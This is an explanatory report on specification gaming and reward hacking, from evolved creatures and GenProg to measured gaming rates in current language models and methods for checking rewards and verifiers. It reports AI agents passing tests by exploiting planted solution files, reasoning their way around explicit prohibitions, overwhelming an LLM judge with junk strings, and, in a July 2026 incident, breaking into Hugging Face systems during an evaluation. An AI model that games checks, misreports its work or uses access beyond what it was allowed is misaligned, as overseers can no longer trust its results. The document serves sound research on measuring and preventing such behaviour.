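Peter Krcah's attempts to breed simulated jumping creatures made of blocks show how a score can rise without any improvement in what it is supposed to measure. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that scored well without moving. He then switched to the height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, since a tower's lowest block stays on the ground. Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as well as before. When he watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot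 off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Under both formulas, body shape could raise the score as well as jumping.

Sometimes the search interferes with the measuring process. In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. With nothing to compare against, the test function gave every candidate a perfect score, even though the programs were still broken. In a separate project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a similar failure from a home experiment, in which the owner of a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for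 hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because there were no bumpers on the back.

In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes on a cable that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier, but the search exploited an error in the simulator. A good solution would stop the aircraft quickly without putting too much stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced nearly perfect solutions, even for heavy bombers. He could find no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. When the braking force was too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero, so a landing that would have been disastrous in reality received a perfect score.

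A simulator can also contain a shortcut that fails in cases its designers didn't expect. Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of cells in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which made the time steps so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed the cells back out, which gave the robot free energy and made it vibrate quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the minimum size of the robots, among other changes.

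These cases matter outside simulators too because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, designers can also make false assumptions about the real world. Their hypothetical example is a traffic management system whose designers assume, perhaps without realising it, that the routing infrastructure has no security vulnerabilities. A capable enough system could find and exploit one.

The judge can be a person, as with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, or a program. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The researchers trained an image classifier to distinguish pictures of the finished task from other pictures, and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. The robot learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a probability of 1.0, although the task was unfinished.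 The classifier's training data did not include this kind of failure.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant at first but then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. He replaced them with random inputs like those in the normal environment, but the organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by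 tracking copying rates in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that was faster than its ancestors. The organisms didn't need to understand the earlier tests to evade them, because those that happened to behave differently during a test survived it.

Some cases fit more than one description. William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point. The model wrongly gave this arrangement a low energy, but we could equally say that the objective lacked a requirement to keep the atoms apart. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had not handled this edge case. After the physicists corrected the model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical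 law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

### What a catalogue can show

The catalogues show that these kinds of failure occur in fields as different as lens design and software repair. They also show that fixing one flaw can leave another in place, as Krcah and Ofria found, though sometimes one fix is enough. When the computer scientist Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed along the ground, they evolved to be tall and fall over. He solved the problem by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

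These cases come from many fields, which supports the argument by Amodei and colleagues that careless design is not their only cause. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes the results look more predictable than they were. The missing test is obvious once someone has explained the empty list, but the people who wrote the tests had not thought of it.

We can't use a catalogue to estimate how often such failures happen, because it doesn't record how many experiments were run. Researchers whose searches worked as intended had no story to send to the mailing lists, and the organisers kept only about a third of the stories they received. This makes failures look more common than they are. On the other hand, exploits that went unnoticed were never reported, and Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fixed the problem and carried on without publishing it. We don't know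 which of these effects is larger. Lehman and colleagues do say that a mismatch between what researchers selected for and what they meant to select for is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but that only compares kinds of surprise and doesn't indicate what share of experiments go wrong.

The mix of cases is also an unreliable guide to current systems. Krakovna's list contains many video games and simulated bodies because contributors worked with them. Terminal Wrench is more relevant to current agents, but its 3,632 exploits all come from environments known to be exploitable, so the number depends on how many runs were collected. To estimate how often gaming occurs, experimenters need to choose the tasks beforehand, decide what will count as gaming, and record the runs in which nothing went wrong.

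### Rates in eight settings

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did this with the suite that includes the empty text file and the email assistant. Three of their eight settings involve coding or a command line, and the other five include recording sales, answering multiple-choice questions and helping customers.

In the customer service setting, the model works for a fictional software company and is supposed to end each conversation by sharing a link that the customer can use to rate it. Another language model plays either a friendly or a belligerent customer. The model can improve its ratings by omitting the link when the customer is angry. Its gaming rate is therefore how often it omits the link with belligerent customers minus how often it does so with friendly ones. For example, a model that omitted the link in 30 percent of belligerent conversations and 10 percent of friendly ones would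 have a gaming rate of 20 percent. The subtraction allows for accidental omissions, although angry conversations might also cause more of them. Negative differences count as zero, so chance alone can give a model a small positive rate.

Gaming is less ambiguous in the two coding settings. The experimenters took problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming exercises, and changed one test for each so that it expected a subtly wrong answer. The model has three attempts, and after each one it sees what every test expected and what its program produced. A program that solves the problem as described will fail the altered test, so a model can pass every test only by writing code that contradicts the description. The experimenters count this as gaming.

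Among the leading models tested, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Models gamed three settings more than most others: the easy coding problems, the sales task, and a multiple-choice test whose prompt revealed that a particular wrong answer would score well.

The most important result is that models gamed more after reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make them better at working through problems step by step. This was true of all four pairs compared, in which developers had made the second model by training the first one further: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. The relative increases ranged from 32 to 170 percent, so a rate of 10 percent would rise to between 13.2 and 27 percent. The smallest increase was for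 OLMo, whose first version had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning. The next smallest was 56 percent.

On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others. All of these models had trained on mathematics and coding problems with automatic checks, so we would expect a larger increase in coding if they had learned to exploit such checks. The larger increase also fits the earlier prediction that further training on a flawed score makes gaming more common. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the leading models' training data, so they could not tell whether training had rewarded exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

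Greater ability accounts for part of the increase. Some of the models without reasoning training made so little progress on the more complicated tasks, such as data entry, that they never had the chance to game them. A more capable model can therefore cheat on more tasks, even if it is no more likely to cheat when it has the chance.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. For every model, more reasoning reduced gaming in at least one task. In the sales task, for example, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales when they reasoned for longer, whereas OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at the high setting. This pattern suggests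 that some exploits are nearly automatic and can be corrected by further thought, while others require the model to work out how it will be scored.

The experimenters also tried two ways of reducing gaming. In the tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, they told the model that it could skip the task or give up. This greatly reduced gaming by the OpenAI and xAI models, but gaming by the others changed little or rose slightly. It worked best in the data-entry setting, where the gaming rate fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. The other method was to forbid the specific exploit, for example by telling the model not to write special-case code for particular tests. This nearly eliminated gaming in the sales task but reduced it much less in coding.

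Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers often won't know about an exploit beforehand, so they can't forbid it so precisely. The results with specific instructions are therefore probably better than a developer could achieve in practice.

### Planted exploits

Most of the models in that suite date from 2025. Two later studies cover newer models and make gaming easier to detect. Researchers often identify exploits by reading a model's actions or asking another language model to do so, which is slow or unreliable. Roth, Samanta and colleagues instead build exploits into the task and use software to record each time a model triggers one.

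The first tests were text-based games in which models had access to a simulated set of files. In some games, one of the files contained the answer. Others had a bug that the model could find by reading the game's source code. The altered Tower of Hanoi, for instance, let players put a large disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, models could read their opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw.

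The experimenters tested 12 models on 21 games, which each model played in series of three. On average, models triggered an exploit in 17.2 percent of these series. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the lowest average, at 8.5 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest, at 28.5 percent. A model's rate for one exploit was a poor predictor of its rate for another. GPT-5.4 never opened a file containing the answer but triggered 28 percent of the planted bugs. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60 percent of series but altered what the opponent saw in only 5.7 percent.

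Planted bugs had the highest average rate, at 34.8 percent, but this figure may include accidents. In Minesweeper, choosing a square that was already open revealed where the mines were, and a careless player could do that without knowing about the bug. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model may trigger a bug by accident, and that a model may open files out of curiosity. The instructions also did not prohibit opening other files. As evidence of deliberate exploitation, they note that models that exploited a file in one round of the word game Wordle almost always did so again in later rounds. This is good evidence that the models remembered the file was useful, but it doesn't show that they thought using it was forbidden.

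Models exploited the games more often as the experimenters made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and the Claude and Gemini models exploited the games less under such pressure. These results suggest that, at least in games, difficulty affects exploitation more than the stakes stated in the prompt do.

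Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 practical tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which agents write code and run commands. They added a folder called "admin" containing the task's reference solution and the tests for marking the agent's work, as if someone had left them there by mistake. They varied how much they told the agent about the problem in its instructions. The table gives the percentage of completed runs in which each agent accessed the solution or the tests.

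| Model | No warning | General warning about exploits | Warning about leaked information | Told not to access solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

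Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer can ask an agent not to exploit flaws without knowing what they are. Under that warning, four of the five models still used the planted files in 12 to 25 percent of runs. Just mentioning an information leak reduced this to less than 6 percent. So, at least with these four models, a developer who can guess the kind of flaw gets most of the benefit of knowing exactly where it is.

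Gemini 3.1 Pro used the files more often after a general warning than without one. Each figure comes from fewer than 90 runs, so a difference of 12 percentage points could be due to chance. But Gemini's rate of 52.3 percent after a warning about leaked information is far above the other models' rates, and chance is very unlikely to explain that.

The figures for runs without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder as indicating that agents should not explore it, but the note only explains what the solution and test files are for. An agent that finds a solution in its working folder might reasonably think it is allowed to use it. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, which contained a full reference solution. It told the user so in its final report and offered to redo the task without that file. The software records this the same way as silent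 copying, although a user who reads the report can decide how much weight to give the result.

The measurements also miss exploits that the experimenters did not plant. An agent that uses a different exploit to pass the tests counts as honest, so Roth and colleagues regard their rates as lower bounds on the overall rate of gaming.

They also ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other benchmarks of the same general behaviour. On ImpossibleBench, where some tests contradict the task description, the models gamed between 78 and 100 percent of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another coding benchmark, they gamed at most 2 percent. GLM-5.2 used the planted files more than the other three but gamed ImpossibleBench the least. How often a model games its objectives therefore depends at least as much on the kind of exploit available and the instructions about it as on the model, so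 a single general rate would mean little.

### Do the models know that nobody wants this?

The models' written reasoning is further evidence that misunderstanding does not fully explain gaming. In one run that Roth and colleagues describe, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the admin folder. Its reasoning acknowledged the prohibition but suggested that running the files might still be acceptable, and by then it had already run both the solution and the tests. After a general warning about exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether using the reference solution would count as an exploit and concluded that it was valid problem-solving. In another run, after being told not to open test files, it wrote that it had read one by accident, then used the information from it.

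These models noticed the relevant instruction and found a reading of it that allowed the exploit. This differs both from misunderstanding what the user wanted and from openly deciding to disobey. However, the excerpts are a small selection, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect why it acts as it does. Specific instructions also worked with most models, which suggests that uncertainty about what is allowed explains some of the behaviour.

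Similar behaviour has appeared in evaluations that were not designed to provoke it. According to Roth and colleagues, METR, which measures the capabilities of AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 gamed 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. At the time, o3 was among the most capable models available. The 2026 results come from different tasks, so comparing them with this figure would not show whether gaming has become more or less common.

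Gaming also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. The estimate is higher when runs that passed by cheating count as successes than when they count as failures. Anyone who quotes a single figure for this model therefore needs to say how cheating was counted.

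In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. The agents went outside the evaluation to do this, so checking only the task and its tests for flaws would probably not have revealed their route.

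## Checking an objective before anything is optimised against it

Researchers found most of the failures in the catalogues by looking at what an optimiser had produced. A developer can find some flaws earlier, without a trained policy, by scoring a few imagined outcomes by hand, comparing the objective with another one, giving the scorer answers of known quality, or asking people about behaviour that no agent has shown yet. The main limitation of these methods is that a person or a program has to come up with the test cases, and a serious edge case is usually one that nobody had in mind.

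### Sanity checks on hand-written rewards

The reward for a self-driving car has to combine progress, safety, comfort, legality and much else into one number. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks for such rewards and applied them to 19 publications. They examined ten of the publications in detail, usually by writing to the authors to find out exactly what the reward was.

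| Check | What it looks for | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving, not for its results | A penalty for changing lanes |
| Preference orderings | Two outcomes that people and the reward rank differently | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Indifference points | More tolerance of risk than people would accept | Driving scores well despite frequent crashes |
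| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in a trained policy that the reward encourages | A car circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't affect the reward | Passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that the reward counts twice | Separate penalties for collisions and for repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | Adjustments made only to improve one agent's performance | Weights tuned until the car drives acceptably |
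| Incomplete description | Missing details of the task | No statement of when a drive ends |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty. Knox and colleagues treat failures of the other four as warnings that call for a closer look.

Simple arithmetic can show whether a driving reward scores a crash above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points if it crashes. If it crashes halfway through a 10-kilometre trip, it scores 5 − 3 = 2 points, whereas a parked car scores 0. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so the reward ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order. Knox and colleagues could make this comparison for nine published reward functions, and seven of them scored the crash higher.

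Raising the penalty to 50 points corrects the order, because the crash now scores −45. People also care how often a car crashes, so the third check is to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score equally. If the car completes a trip with probability p, its average score is 10p − 45(1 − p). This equals the parked car's score of 0 when p is about 0.82, or 4.5 completed trips for every crash. The car covers 45 kilometres on those trips and 5 on the one that ends in a crash, so the break-even rate is one crash every 50 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than that scores higher by driving than by staying parked. Because the car earns 1 point per kilometre, requiring a million kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of a million points.

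None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, whose crash rate Knox and colleagues estimated roughly from accident statistics. Even the strictest would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

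One objection is that an agent facing a huge crash penalty may learn never to move, because it drives badly at first. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen and suggest starting with a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Either way, the final objective reflects how much risk people would accept.

This comparison works because a crash and a parked car come to mind easily and people agree on how to rank them. Checking for missing attributes is harder because designers must list everything that matters, and the experts who evolved lenses and rock layouts left out requirements they found too obvious to mention. The loophole check usually needs a trained policy. Designers look for a pattern of bad behaviour, edit it out of a run, and compare the scores of the two versions. If the edited run scores lower,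 the reward encourages the bad behaviour. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes checking by hand for unintended incentives as impractical in a domain as complex as driving and calls for automatic methods.

Designers often look for loopholes informally by training an agent, watching it and adjusting the reward. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. This process probably removes the most obvious loopholes, and Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic ones in the driving literature. However, they suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the agents used in testing. If so, the final agent is under more optimisation pressure than the test agents were, and it may find a loophole that the designers missed.

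### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A reward model may be a neural network with millions of parameters, so nobody can check it by reading it. If a trusted reward is available, developers can measure how far the learned one is from it. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because two rewards can differ everywhere and still favour exactly the same behaviour. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a measure that removes the differences that cannot change behaviour before comparing the rewards.

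Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one such difference. Another is *potential shaping*. Designers give each state s a number Φ(s), such as how close it is to the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1, and an agent gains as much by approaching the goal as it loses by retreating, so going round in a circle adds nothing to its total. If the designers added reward for progress without subtracting any for retreat, an agent could collect that reward repeatedly by circling.

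EPIC removes any shaping of this kind by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′), where a is the action taken, with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

E is the average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises Φ(s), the first term falls, but the average of −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

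Comparing rewards directly can reveal a problem that training would hide. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for an agent crossing a small grid. When the agent always moved where it intended, the best route was the same under both rewards, so training would not have distinguished them. On a slippery grid, however, one of the rewards made it worth taking a detour to avoid falling off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the rewards was 0.27, and calculating it did not require building the slippery grid.

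A small distance also limits how much true reward an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but only if the sample covers the moves that optimised agents make. Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance and ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward. For every move, K times its frequency in the sample must be at least its frequency under either optimised policy. Suppose one sampled move in a million is in the CoastRunners lagoon, but the optimised boat makes half its moves there. Then K is at least 500,000, and the limit is too loose to be useful even at a distance of 0.001. If the sample contains no moves in the lagoon, no value of K is large enough and the theorem doesn't apply.

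To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward they called Mirage for a maze in which an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matched the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the maze, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward on moves sampled from an agent acting at random, and 0.00005 on moves sampled from an expert. A reward learned from preference comparisons was farther from the true reward on the same samples, at 0.069 and 0.100. Yet agents trained on that learned reward got an average true reward of −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward, whereas agents trained on Mirage got −30.4.

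Mixing random and expert moves raised Mirage's distance to 0.397, because the mixed moves often led round the wall and then away from the goal. Broad sampling is therefore worthwhile, but this result comes from a small maze. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that any method that tests a reward only by its outputs, including training a policy on it, gives information only about the moves covered by the test.

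EPIC's adjustment combines states at random, so it may evaluate a learned reward on physically impossible moves, such as jumping across a room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) notes that the reward's values are inaccurate for these moves because they lie outside its training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that lack many of the possible moves. *STARC* (2023) criticises EPIC's guarantee because the limit on the loss grows with the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. It proves that no measure built like EPIC guarantees a loss that is small compared with the difference between what those policies earn.

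Outside benchmarks, there is also rarely a true reward to compare with. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by similarity and trusting the larger groups more, since several training methods produced similar results. This seems reasonable unless the models share a mistake, for instance because they were trained on data from the same raters.

### Testing the scorer with answers of known quality

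A developer who has a correct answer can test a scorer by changing the answer and checking whether the score responds as it should. Writing 0.5 instead of 1/2 should make no difference, but an answer changed so that it is wrong should lose the reward. Removing items from a correctly sorted list would have exposed the flaw in the sorting program, since the tests would have passed the shortened list. A developer might well try deletion as a routine change without suspecting that flaw.

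Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Gaia2* to test the verifier for a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. The verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference solution, such as a list of the emails and calendar entries the agent should create. It requires an exact match for some details, such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to judge others, such as the wording of the reply. Froger and colleagues altered the reference actions in ways they knew would keep the solution valid or make it invalid, then checked the verifier's verdicts.

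They point out that such tests are fast but catch only anticipated behaviour, and that the altered solutions may not resemble what real agents do, so they also labelled 450 real runs by hand. The verifier agreed with 98 percent of the labels, and 99 percent of the runs it accepted were correct. A simpler verifier, which gave a language model all the criteria at once, agreed with 72 percent, and 53 percent of the runs it accepted were correct.

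These are good results, but the 450 runs came from various models attempting the benchmark, and a policy trained against the verifier may behave quite differently. Froger and colleagues saw this when they used an early version of the verifier as a reward. In tasks that only required sending the user an answer, the agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated strings of code. These contained no useful information, but they overwhelmed the judging model, which accepted them. Adding a general check on message style stopped the exploit. Anyone writing the altered reference solutions would have been unlikely to think of including such a message.

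*Fuzzing* automates the production of test cases. A program generates many altered inputs and records how the software under test responds. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies it to verifiers for maths answers, code and tool calls, which are structured instructions from a language model to another program. The process has five stages:

1. Write some tasks with known correct answers.
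2. Generate altered answers of various kinds, each labelled as correct or incorrect.
3. Run a faulty verifier and a stricter one on the same answers.
4. Save every decision.
5. Calculate error rates from the saved decisions and examine the answers that only the faulty verifier accepted.

Ray wrote the faulty verifiers himself, with bugs meant to resemble common mistakes. The maths verifier, for example, accepted a response if its first number was right, even if the final answer was wrong. On average over ten runs, the faulty verifiers accepted 83 percent of 120 wrong maths answers, 87 percent of 500 wrong tool calls and 56 percent of 100 wrong programs. The stricter ones accepted none. Because Ray planted the bugs and chose the alterations, these rates don't indicate how often verifiers in use fail.

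The method is useful because it links errors to the checks that would prevent them. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced the number of wrong maths answers accepted from 100 of 120 to 28. A check for contradictory answers then made no difference, and stricter comparison of numbers eliminated the rest. For tool calls, checking the tool's name reduced the errors from 437 of 500 to 374, and checking the values passed to it reduced them to 187. But the size of each drop also depends on how many test cases of each kind the fuzzer produced, so it doesn't reliably show which check would matter most in training.

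Ray also tested three existing open-source programs. The first, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong maths answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer. Ray describes this as a mismatch with his stricter rule, and a developer with a looser rule might consider those answers acceptable. A verifier based on the mathematics library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the whole set, compared with 90 for math-verify. The third program, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it couldn't read any of them. A scorer's error count therefore means little without the number of answers it evaluated.

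Fuzzing can reveal any flaw that one of its programmed alterations triggers, including flaws the programmer didn't suspect. It is much less likely to find an exploit that takes many coordinated steps, like the strings of code in Gaia2. Finding those requires a search guided by the score, such as one run by an agent told to look for exploits.

### Asking people about hypothetical behaviour

When developers train a reward model on human judgements, most of the examples come from ordinary situations, where several different rewards may agree. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a train so that it kills one person instead of several. Suppose that in every training example the other track is either empty or has more people on it than the train's current track.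 A person who wants as few deaths as possible and a person who refuses to cause any death by acting would label all of these examples identically. Their labels would differ when the other track has at least one person on it but fewer than the current track. Such cases are rare, so waiting for them to occur is inefficient.

ReQueST creates edge cases deliberately. It first collects data from an agent acting at random, then uses the data to train a model that predicts what happens after each action. This model lets it compose sequences of behaviour without carrying them out. A person labels each step of a sequence as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns from the labels. The process repeats until the person is satisfied, and an agent acts on the learned reward only after that.

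ReQueST searches for four kinds of sequence:

- Uncertain sequences, on which several copies of the reward model disagree, so that a label is likely to change their predictions.
- Sequences with the highest predicted reward, which may turn out to be exploits.
- Sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which show whether the reward model has the right idea of what is unsafe.
- Sequences unlike any that the person has already labelled.

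The high-reward sequences are the most relevant to specification gaming because an optimiser would aim for them. A person can reject them before any agent pursues them. Each search also favours sequences to which the prediction model assigns high probability. Without this constraint, the search may return incomprehensible or impossible sequences, but if the constraint is too strong, it returns only ordinary behaviour.

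Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on handwritten digits, a navigation task and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The methods they compared it with learned to recognise no unsafe states, and the resulting agents failed 75 percent of the time. But all the users were simulated. A real person might miss what is wrong with a sequence, as the raters did when a robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

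ReQueST goes further than the other checks because it searches for high scores, but it searches inside the prediction model, so it can reveal only exploits that the model can represent. In CoastRunners, it might show a person the boat circling in the lagoon if the model had learned that the targets reappear. A boat steering at random might rarely hit those targets, which would leave the model with little data to learn from. Exploits that depend on a simulator bug or an unprotected file would be even harder to represent.

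### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even after thorough checks, an agent may meet a situation its designer never considered. *Inverse reward design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) addresses this by having the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and assume that this evidence is reliable only for the situations the designer had in mind.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to favour dirt paths over grass. Her test map contains dirt, grass and the target, but no lava. When the robot later encounters lava, her reward function has no meaningful value for it.

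Suppose reaching the target is worth 10 points, each square of dirt subtracts 1 point, and lava is worth 0 because Alice never gave it a value. A short route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, for a score of 10 − 4 = 6. A longer route crosses eight squares of dirt and scores 2, so a robot that maximises this reward as written drives through the lava.

Inverse reward design infers what Alice values from the reward she wrote. It assumes that she was more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour on her test map that she truly values. The probability of her writing it is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the average true value of that behaviour and β represents how good she is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate which true rewards are plausible. Alice's map had no lava, so changing the value she wrote for lava would not have changed the robot's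 behaviour there. The 0 she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava's true value, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start.

The robot may cross the lava even if it is uncertain about the lava's value. Suppose it considers values of −20, 0 and +20 equally likely. The short route would then score −14, 6 or 26. That averages 6, which beats the longer route's 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible case. The short route's worst score is −14 and the longer route's is 2, so the robot avoids the lava.

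The same reasoning can help when two measures agree only in testing. In another experiment, both of the robot's sensors identified the terrain correctly on the training map, but on the new map lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that followed the written reward literally could go to the lava, while the cautious robot chose a target on which both sensors agreed. In a harder version, the robot received only 50 raw measurements for each square and had no category for lava. The cautious robot still avoided lava more often than the literal one, although both performed worse when the reward depended on a classifier that had to label lava as dirt, grass or target.

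A drawback of worst-case planning is that the robot in the example would avoid the unfamiliar square even if it were worth +20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask its designer about such cases, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops a version that asks the designer further questions about the reward. The possibilities the robot considers must also include something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested only rewards that are weighted sums of measured features, and they note that probably no such sum would capture what Alice wanted if the robot described terrain by its colour values.

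Inverse reward design is therefore best suited to edge cases caused by new environments, even if nobody can name them beforehand, and poorly suited to exploits already available in the environment the designer used. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their two-sensor experiment to the boat race, where points and winning may go together at design time but not later. But the lagoon was part of the game in which OpenAI trained the boat. If the method worked out what behaviour the points reward leads to in that game, it would treat the circling as evidence that the researchers wanted it. To catch the problem, the researchers would have had to search the game for high scores themselves and notice that the best ones came from a boat that never finished the race.

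## Adversarial search for flaws in tests and verifiers

When the scorer is a test suite or another program, a developer can search for exploits before training starts. The usual method is to tell a capable language model to earn the reward without doing the task. Each exploit points to a flaw the developer can try to repair. Repairs need care because a stricter verifier may also reject legitimate work.

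### Accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work

A verifier can accept wrong work (a *false positive*), as when the tests for the sorting program accepted an empty list. It can also reject correct work (a *false negative*), as when a program that compares text marks 0.5 wrong because the answer key contains 1/2.

Training can tolerate many of these errors if they are random. If a verifier accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of correct ones, a correct answer receives an average reward of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. Training on maths and code usually generates several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so learning depends on the difference between these two rewards, here 0.5. The difference would be 1 with a perfect verifier, and in general it is 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, where ρ⁺ is the false positive rate and ρ⁻ the false negative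 rate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, although in some training setups they also lower the final accuracy.

Real verifiers tend to make the same mistake every time, so the policy can learn to adapt to it. Suppose a verifier rejects correct answers in one format. Those answers get no reward, so training shifts the policy towards other formats and the flaw stops mattering. But if the verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word, training makes that word more common and the verifier's errors more frequent.

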